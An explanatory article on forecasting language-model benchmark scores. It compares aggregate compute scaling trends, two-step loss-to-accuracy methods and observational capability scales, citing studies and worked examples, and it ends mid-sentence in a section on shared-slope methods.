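# Predicting the capabilities of new AI models: aggregate scaling trends versus model-specific details

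## What is being predicted, and from what information

Forecasting an AI model's capabilities means estimating how well it will do at some task before anyone has measured it. The target is nearly always a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. The forecaster has to predict the score of a model that is about to be released, and the question is which facts about the model help most.

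Some of the information that could be used for a prediction is aggregate: the amount of computation used in training, the release date, and how the scores of many earlier models rose with computation and time. An aggregate trend is a relationship fitted across many models using only such facts. The rest of the information is specific to the one model: its architecture, the mix of text it learned from, what its developer did to it after the main training run, and how well that developer usually does this.

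Scores from 2023 show why it is not obvious whether to forecast from scale or from model-specific details. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's second generation of openly released language models, compared four models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects where guessing earns 25%. Falcon 7B scored 26.2%, MPT 7B 26.8%, Llama 1 7B 35.1% and Llama-2 7B 45.3%. A forecaster who knew only the models' size would have had little basis for predicting their scores. But scale explains a great deal when the training recipe is fixed. Within the Llama 2 family, scores rise steadily with size, from 45.3% at 7 billion parameters to 54.8% at 13 billion, 62.6% at 34 billion and 68.9% at 70 billion.

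### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. Where a developer does not publish it, forecasters usually estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from counting. For each token the model makes a forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, and costs about twice as much. Two operations plus four gives six per parameter per token. Llama-2 7B has 7 billion parameters and read 2 trillion tokens, so

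6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which leaves out some of the computation used to relate each token to earlier ones, because that part is small unless the context is very long compared with the model's width.

Chip-hours give a second estimate of the training compute. Touvron and colleagues reported 184,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the 7B model. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so running at full speed throughout would give about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND figure is 41% of that. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for that research group's database of models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%, so the two estimates are consistent.

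They agree because Meta published everything. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network on any one token, N should count only the active parameters, and a developer may not disclose that number. For many closed models, neither N nor D is public. Epoch AI gives its estimates 90% intervals, which extend a factor of 3 in either direction for the good estimates, 10 for the middling ones and 31 for the speculative ones, including GPT-4's. It infers some estimates from a model's benchmark scores, by working out the compute that would probably have produced them. The documentation advises excluding these from any analysis of whether compute predicts scores, because they can't test that relationship.

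The 6ND figure also covers only pretraining, the first and largest training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Meta released Llama 2 both as a pretrained model and as Llama 2-Chat, which was post-trained for dialogue. The two behave quite differently but have the same 6ND estimate. The figure also leaves out inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer, which rises if the model reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, concluded that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and inference, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. It also noted that the public knows little about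 how most leading models are built. A forecaster in 2026 therefore has a compute figure that is often uncertain and omits a growing part of what makes models more capable.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same recipe, like the Llama 2 models above. When we compare models within a family, compute varies while most of the details stay the same.

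### Why forecasters use the logit scale

A straight line fitted to percentage scores eventually predicts impossible values, below 0 or above 100. Its predictions become inaccurate well before that, because the same improvement in a model changes a middling score much more than one near 0 or 100.

The standard remedy is to convert each score y, written as a fraction, to its log-odds, or logit: ln(y/(1−y)). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as a step towards separating the effects of compute, date, developer and individual model. They found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Depending on where a model starts, this raises its score from 10% to about 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. These steps are equal on the logit scale,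 so an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line that a forecaster can fit and extend.

The slope also determines how much an error in the compute estimate changes the prediction. Suppose the trend puts a new model at 50%. If its compute is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, the prediction could be anywhere from 41% to 59%. With a factor of 31, the range is 24% to 76%. Neither range accounts for differences in recipe.

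The logit is infinite at 0 and 100%, so analysts move extreme scores slightly away from these limits before converting them. Some analyses also rescale multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, because guessing alone would otherwise earn a score above zero.

### Who is forecasting

How much the details are worth depends on who holds them, and when.

A developer about to start an expensive training run knows the whole recipe and can do something nobody outside can: train small versions with it and extend the curve. The details hardly enter the formula at all. They help by staying constant from the small runs to the large one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget in this way. The approach struggles when the benchmark is hard. If every small model scores near zero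 there is almost no slope to fit, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) shows an ordinary fit in that situation overshooting the larger model's score. (Its remedy is to give the small models graded amounts of help, so that their scores rise off the floor.)

Even developers sometimes lack the information they need to forecast a model's capabilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need either a family of models trained at several scales or meaningful scores from a broad population of models. A developer with a new architecture or a single training run has neither.

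Before a model's release, an outsider may know only its name, developer and release date. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) tested how well language models can forecast performance from similarly limited information. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each received a short public description of an AI system and a few sample questions from a benchmark, then predicted the system's accuracy. Their forecasts ranked the better system higher in 77 to 80% of pairs, compared with 64% for always ranking the newer one higher. In a separate comparison, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly from the name alone and 82.0% with the full description, so nearly all the advantage came from the name.

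Simple information explains some of this accuracy. A regression on the version numbers and words like "mini" or "pro" in the systems' names, plus the provider and date, ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly. The rest may be partly memory, since these systems came out before the language models' training data ended, and the data could include discussion of how good they were, which a real forecaster would not have before a release. In a fairer test on systems released after the cutoff, Claude still beat ordering by release date by 8 percentage points, but it beat the regression by only 3, with an interval that reaches zero. Its gain over the date came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against everyone else's; within either group it did no better than the date. Knowing the developer therefore seems to help an outsider make predictions before release, but it is hard to show that more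 detailed knowledge adds much.

Outsiders' predictions improve quickly after a model is released, because some of its scores are public and only the rest need to be predicted. On the same post-cutoff systems, Shan and colleagues found that published scores on other benchmarks gave the best ordering, at 83%. A big release now comes with scores on 40 or more benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected such scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the table filled. They then predicted the scores of 27 models, using only data from models released earlier and a few of each model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

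The last figure overstates the method's accuracy because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, revealing ten automatically makes a third of the errors zero. Their other test, which hid half of each model's scores and counted only the hidden ones, is a better guide to typical accuracy. The error there was 4.6 points. Still, a few measurements of the new model evidently help a lot, even without knowledge of its architecture or data, because its scores already reflect how it was built and trained.

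### How to judge a prediction

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap between prediction and result, regardless of whether the prediction was too high or too low. Misses of 2, 3 and 13 points have a mean of 6 and a median of 3. Forecasting errors tend to include a few very large ones, which raise the mean much more than the median, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians. A median from one study can't be compared directly with a mean from another.

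Variation in evaluation scores limits how small a forecast's error can usefully get. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating an evaluation with identical prompts can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using a different harness (the software that poses the questions and marks the answers) can move it by more than 5. A two-point forecast error may therefore reflect only this variation.

Errors are also hard to interpret without a naive baseline, a simple guess that the method should beat. Shan and colleagues used a flat guess of 50%. On one collection of benchmarks, the root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily, was 25 points for this guess and 13 for their method. On another, the errors were 20 and 17, a much smaller improvement, although 17 on its own sounds only slightly worse than 13. Other sensible baselines are the average score on the benchmark and a prediction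 based on release date.

Predictions also differ in which models the method has already seen. A curve fitted to all the data will look good on that data, so a backtest fits the method on older or weaker models and scores it on newer or stronger ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) predicts performance from a capability scale shared across model families. It fitted the method on 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and tested it on 30 with more. Ruan et al. also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. This is a stricter test than a backtest, because nobody can tune a formula to models that don't exist yet.

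Hiding scores at random is an easier test because it mostly tests interpolation, meaning prediction inside the range of known models. Predicting new frontier models usually requires extrapolating beyond that range. The Llama 2 scores on MMLU show the difference. All four sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises in proportion to parameters. A straight line on the logit scale through the 7B and 70B scores predicts 61.9% for the 34B model, which scored 62.6%, and 51.9% for the 13B model, which scored 54.8%. A line through the 7B and 13B scores predicts 77.4% for the 70B model, which scored 68.9%. Fitting the line to all three smaller models lowers the 70B prediction to 70.2%, largely because the extrapolation in compute is then twofold instead of fivefold.

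Larger tests show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) backtested curves on public models and found a mean absolute error of 6 points when predicting aggregate scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The error grew with larger increases. Individual tasks were harder to predict than aggregates, though the curves still beat a baseline that used each task's average. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to several independent samples of 128 tiny training runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample implied a different floor for the model's error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives this growing uncertainty for a simple power law, where uncertainty about the exponent affects the forecast more the further it lies from the pilot runs. The derivation assumes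 that the curve itself doesn't change, but a change in the training data or the optimisation method can shift it.

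## From training compute to a benchmark score

Forecasters usually extend the curve of loss against training compute to predict a new model's loss, then convert that loss into a benchmark score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and these values are averaged over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Forecasters predict loss first because it falls smoothly as training runs get bigger, whereas a benchmark score can stay at the level of guessing through several rounds of scaling and then climb quickly.

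### The two formulas

The first step is a power law. In terms of parameters N and training tokens D, its usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The forecaster fits all five constants to small training runs. If the developer always divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula simplifies to one in compute alone:

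L = E + a × C^(−b)

The second step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns loss into accuracy:

accuracy = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing and m is the highest attainable score, which is 1 unless some questions are faulty. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m, and k sets how steep the curve is.

To illustrate how these steps fit together with invented numbers, suppose a developer's small runs give L = 1.8 + (C/10²⁰)^(−0.15), and a four-option multiple-choice benchmark has g = 0.25, m = 1, L₀ = 2.2 and k = 8.

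| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.80 | 25.6% |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 30.9% |
| 10²² | 2.30 | 48.1% |
| 10²³ | 2.15 | 69.2% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. But accuracy rises by more each time, by 5 points, then 17, then 21, because the loss is moving into the steep part of the sigmoid.

Suppose the developer has not yet trained the largest model and wants to predict its score, which will turn out to be 69.2%. If the first step puts the loss 0.03 too high, the forecast drops to 64.8%. The second step can cause a larger error. If the developer has only the two smallest models to fit, and the smallest one's score is one point too high, the sigmoid becomes much too shallow and the forecast falls to 48%. This happens because a score close to guessing contains very little information about the curve's steepness. If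 the developer fits the 10²¹ and 10²² models instead, a one-point error in the larger one's score moves the forecast by only about 2 points.

### How well the first step works

Loss forecasts can be very accurate, but only with careful fitting. Delphi, an openly released series of language models, provides a good test because its main scaling runs share one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods that use 81 of these runs, with at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, to predict the loss of seven runs with 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. A standard power law missed by 0.149 nats on average, and the Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018. The best method missed by 0.009. It started from the power law and used a neural network for tabular data to predict the remaining error from each run's configuration. It still missed by 0.032 on the largest run, which used 333 times as much compute as the largest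 run in the fit.

With the sigmoid from the example, an error of 0.149 would shift the predicted accuracy by about 20 points, and an error of 0.009 by a little over one. So details of the individual runs can improve predictions even when the overall recipe stays the same, at least for someone with dozens of earlier runs to learn from.

The small runs also have to be well tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* fits a curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tests its forecast at 268 million. With 4 combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a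 developer tunes every size equally lightly, the smallest models will probably fall furthest short of their best achievable loss, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

### Developers' forecasts of their own models

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law to the loss of smaller models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the model's loss on internal code, and the prediction was very close.

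OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It fitted a power law directly to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, without predicting the loss first. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. It published a graph only for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was again very close. The predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

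This was a real forecast over a very large range of compute, so it is stronger evidence than a backtest. But the method only works on problems that the small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. The forecast therefore left out the hardest problems, where it would have been most informative about new abilities. The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models got worse with scale but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

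Meta used the full two-step method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta first predicted the probability the model would give to correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and then converted this to accuracy with a sigmoid. It fitted the sigmoid to its small runs and the older Llama 2 models, even though Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute and was slightly too low. This result covers only one benchmark and doesn't show how often such a forecast would succeed.

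A 2024 experiment with smaller open models gives a better idea of typical errors. Researchers trained a "model ladder", a series of small models, to predict the accuracy of two larger models with the same recipe. One of the larger models had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took 1% of the compute used for these two models. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. On four other tasks the average error was 6.9 points, often because the scores were noisier. Using fewer ladder models to save compute tended to make the predictions worse.

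All of these forecasts hold the data, architecture and training method fixed. The constants in both formulas apply to one such combination, so the forecasts' accuracy doesn't carry over to other developers' models. A rival could not have used OpenAI's curve to predict GPT-4, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its data, and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Training a separate ladder would have helped the rival predict its own next model, not GPT-4.

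### Predictions across developers

An outsider has to fit one curve to models with different recipes. This can go wrong at the second step, from loss to benchmark score, even if the outsider knows every model's loss. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared models' loss on general text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using over 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models from different points in training). Changing the training data moved the models onto a clearly different curve, while changing the architecture, even from a transformer to the quite different Mamba design, hardly moved them. Two developers could therefore train models with equal loss on general text and get different benchmark results because their data differ.

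Epoch AI's 2023 backtests had a mean error of 6 points over a tenfold increase in compute, which is respectable for a strictly aggregate method that mixes models trained with different recipes. The backtests covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Epoch AI calculated a loss for each model from its parameters and tokens, so models of the same size and data quantity got the same value regardless of recipe. It then fitted a sigmoid to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the stronger ones.

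Predictions for individual tasks were less consistent. More than half had errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger ones, particularly for tasks scored by multiple choice. The fitted curve also gave little indication of a coming steep rise in score when all the models used to fit it were weak. Forecasts further ahead were correspondingly imprecise. Epoch AI expected BIG-Bench scores to pass 80%, roughly human level, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but reached 90% confidence only at 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much compute.

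A simpler approach is to plot accuracy directly against estimated compute, as Denain (2025) did for Epoch AI's own benchmark results in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP scored around or below the level of guessing, partly because they did not parse the question format correctly. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter. At these slopes, a threefold error in the compute estimate shifts the prediction by about 6 points on GPQA Diamond and 8 on MATH Level 5.

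The sample is now old. The newer models that Denain names, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, date from December 2024 and January 2025, and they scored above older models with the same compute. Later models often also used more compute, so the slope partly reflects better methods. Many top performers, including OpenAI's o1, are missing because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for them. For a forecaster in late 2026, the slopes are a rough historical guide to how scores rose with compute, but not a reliable way to predict a new frontier model's score.

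### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the link between compute and performance weakens. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On these benchmarks the model doesn't write out an answer. Instead, the evaluation software works out a result for each question as follows:

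1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option, among everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability of all the listed options, to get the correct option's share.
4. Count the question as right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

For each question, the study measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step preserves the order of the models, so rank correlations don't change. After the third step, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

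Performance becomes less predictable at the third step because that is where the probabilities of the wrong options first enter the calculation. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2, it gets the question right. If it instead gives one wrong option 0.6, it gets the question wrong. The correct option has the same probability in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that probability would not be enough to predict whether the model gets the question right.

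More compute can turn a right answer into a wrong one while the loss improves. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct option has half the total, so the model answers correctly. A larger model has learned that the answer should look like one of the options. It gives the correct option 0.04, but it gives a tempting wrong one 0.06 and the other two 0.01 each. The correct option's probability has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen to a third, and the model answers wrongly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

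These fluctuations might cancel out over a benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that they don't, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. Their correlations are for single questions, however, and average scores can be much smoother. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study by researchers at Apple, found that loss and several similar measures each fitted average accuracy closely (R² above 0.95) for models with one recipe. The wrong options seem to do the most harm to forecasts of individual questions and small tasks. They are also a reason to expect the sigmoid to differ between developers, because different training data can make different wrong answers more likely.

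### How many tasks scale predictably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested how many of 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study improved smoothly as loss fell. It counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

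Lourie and colleagues' 39% is the share of tasks with one convenient shape, and shouldn't be read as the share that anyone could forecast. It is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that more than half of individual tasks had errors below 10%, because the two measure different things. A task whose score barely changes has no useful trend but is still easy to predict within 10 points. Lourie and colleagues also counted sudden jumps as irregular, although a sigmoid can describe a jump once some models are past its beginning.

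Lourie and colleagues' evidence on experimental set-up is more worrying for forecasters. They compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found three with visibly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options and differed in other details. The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

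The Apple study challenged this pessimism later in 2025. Its researchers dropped the loss altogether and fitted accuracy to compute with

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves had often fitted the small models better, but errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

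The result shows that accuracy can be quite predictable under favourable conditions. All the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters and the same recipe, the extrapolation was short, and the fit excluded models within 5 points of guessing. When the researchers changed the training data to a web-only dataset, the formula still fitted eight general tasks, but performance on code and mathematics fell to chance. The formula also extrapolates poorly when the range of model sizes is too narrow. When fitted to the MMLU scores of the two smallest Llama 2 models, with the guessing rate set at 25%, it overshoots the 70B model's score by 8.5 points, exactly as the straight line on the logit scale did.

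Some newer methods do not use a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on data from many public models, that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for sigmoid curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. A developer can use it partway through a training run, but outsiders do not have the early checkpoints it would need to predict an unreleased model's accuracy.

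For hard benchmarks, the most promising results come from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which gave small models varying amounts of help. Some hints revealed part of a worked solution, and others let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The paper then fitted a single sigmoid in which help and compute both raise accuracy, and set the help to zero to make the forecast. Using Delphi models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the forecast came within 3 points of the 10²³ FLOP model's 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOP.

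Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst failures resembled the worked example above. For example, it used two small Qwen2.5 models with scores near zero to predict that the 32B model would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but the actual score was 12%. The forecasts with hints were sensitive to noise in the small runs. On Delphi, their average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained most of the small models several times from different random starting points, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

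## A shared capability scale across model families

Developers use different training recipes, so compute alone is a poor basis for predicting one developer's model from another's. A single family also rarely has enough models to fit a curve. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a measure of capability calculated from the models' own benchmark scores. They call the resulting formulas observational scaling laws because they fit them to existing models rather than training new ones.

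### The three equations

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers may be enough to summarise a model's scores on many benchmarks:

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

Bᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i, and S is a short list of latent capabilities, meaning ones that nobody measures directly. The weights γᵢ set how much each capability counts on that benchmark. The dot means multiplying each capability by its weight and adding the results.

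To find S, Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (pretrained, with no instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmark scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

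These percentages partly reflect how different the models were. The largest used nearly 50,000 times as much compute as the smallest, and over a range that wide, almost any two benchmarks will rank the models similarly.

The next equation connects the capabilities to training compute C:

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here θ_f is how quickly capabilities rise with compute in family f, and ν_f is the level they start from. Together they describe how efficiently the family's recipe turns compute into capability. Within families, the first component was close to linear in log compute, with R² above 0.9. This is encouraging, but less so for the families with only three or four models, because a straight line fits so few steadily improving models quite easily.

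The last equation predicts accuracy Y on some new task:

logit(Y) ≈ β · S + α

The method's strongest assumption is that neither β nor α depends on the model family, so models with the same capabilities should get the same score on the new task, no matter who trained them or how. If that is roughly true, a forecaster can fit the curve to models from every family at once.

Substituting the second equation into the third gives logit(Y) ≈ w_f × log C + b_f, which is an ordinary compute scaling law for one family. The method is therefore consistent with those laws, and it attributes the differences between families' curves to differences in efficiency.

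### Converting capability into compute

To make capability easier to interpret, Ruan and colleagues expressed it as the amount of compute a Llama-2 model would need to match the model in question. Their formula for GSM8K, when models answer directly without step-by-step reasoning, shows how this works. It uses the other seven benchmarks, with each score written as a fraction:

logit(Y) = 1.53 MMLU + 1.30 ARC + 1.22 HellaSwag + 0.75 WinoGrande + 0.16 TruthfulQA + 0.13 XWinograd + 1.92 HumanEval − 5.97

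For a Llama-2 model, the same quantity is about 1.09 × log₁₀(C) − 4.77, with C in units of 10²¹ FLOP.

Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model from a family trained on synthetic text. Its seven scores, multiplied by their weights, add up to 4.23. Subtracting 5.97 gives a logit of −1.74, which corresponds to a predicted GSM8K score of 15%. A Llama-2 model reaches the same logit when log₁₀(C) = (−1.74 + 4.77)/1.09 = 2.78, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Phi-2 used 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so its training recipe let it match the predicted GSM8K score of a Llama-2 model trained with about 27 times as much compute.

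The same calculation for other models, from the scores that Ruan and colleagues collected, gives:

| Model | Actual compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Llama-2-equivalent compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 79 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 844 | 1.0 |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7.2 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 364 | 2.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,296 | 1,918 | 1.5 |
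| Phi-1.5 | 1.17 | 120 | 103 |
| Phi-2 | 22.7 | 605 | 27 |

The Llama-2 models' equivalent compute is close to their actual compute, as it should be. BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2, yet its equivalent compute is about one-fourteenth of Phi-2's. This is partly because BLOOM's developers trained it on many languages, and the formula gives hardly any weight to the one multilingual benchmark, XWinograd. Phi-2's compute figure also leaves out the compute that other models used to write its synthetic training text. Even so, a forecaster who knew only these two models' compute would have ranked them in the wrong order.

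Llama-2-equivalent FLOP is a summary of benchmark scores expressed in units of compute, so a graph with it on the horizontal axis looks misleadingly like an ordinary plot of performance against compute. In July 2024 Ruan and colleagues revised their paper to stress that the predictions come from benchmark scores and not from training FLOP.

### How well the capability scale predicts

The main test used four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier research had labelled "emergent", because small models scored near chance and performance then seemed to jump. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to the 47 weaker models and predicted the performance of the 30 stronger ones. They made the test harder for the two arithmetic tasks by lowering the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual level, since too many models below the usual cutoff were already nearly perfect. They also removed GSM8K from the predictors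 for these tasks because it may include the same arithmetic.

The capability scale predicted the stronger models well on all four tasks, and raw compute did much worse. This didn't depend much on where the researchers drew the line between weak and strong models. The three-component version of the scale had lower overall error than compute in seven of the eight set-ups they tried on these tasks. Compute did better at predicting the average score across BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, possibly because averaging removes noise, but it still predicted the Phi models poorly.

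The later check on 20 newer models covered eight families and included Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used in the fit. The predictions for the emergent tasks were accurate. Those for GSM8K with direct answers were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than predictions based on compute.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. They used instruction-tuned models and two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models were more than 10 points ahead of the rest. But the test set had only three results, for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the strongest models.

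The fitted weights also differ a lot between the two agent benchmarks. MMLU has a weight of 2.34 for AgentBench and −0.10 for AgentBoard, while GSM8K has −0.42 and 2.28. But HumanEval, the programming benchmark, has a large weight in both formulas, so programming ability seems to be a good guide to agent performance in these models. The other weights may just reflect the small number of models and the strong correlations between their benchmark scores.

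*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested the approach on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, predicting the scores of the top 20% of models on each subtask from the rest. The mean squared error on the transformed scores was 3.56 using model size alone, 1.47 using principal components, and 1.16 using Kearns's method, which uses size to help estimate the capabilities and allows for measurement error in each benchmark. The improvement over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one subtask.

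Kearns also objects to calling the first component a capability, because it mostly tracks model size. This objection matters to anyone who wants to know what a benchmark measures, but less to a forecaster, as long as the component predicts the next score.

The capability scale predicts better than compute in these tests because a model's scores already reflect how its developer built it. The prediction therefore accounts for model-specific details through their effects on the scores, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what those details are.

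The drawback is that somebody has to evaluate the model first. Before a release, an outsider may have an estimate of the new model's compute but doesn't know its capabilities S. Ruan and colleagues' comparison therefore shows only that, once a model is out, eight familiar scores predict a ninth better than its compute does. It doesn't establish which of the two would better forecast an unreleased model. Any problem with those scores also affects the scale. If benchmark questions leaked into the training data, the model will look more capable than it is, and forecasts for other tasks will be too high.

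### Forecasting a model before it has scores

In principle, a forecaster could use the equation linking capability to compute to predict how capable a future model will be. But each family has its own slope and starting level, which the forecaster has to estimate from that family's earlier models. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating from compute within one family typically takes at least five models. Even then it was unreliable, working on one task and failing on another for both Qwen1.5 and OPT.

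Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced the amount of family data needed by assuming that all families share the same slopes. Each latent skill follows

skill = family efficiency + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

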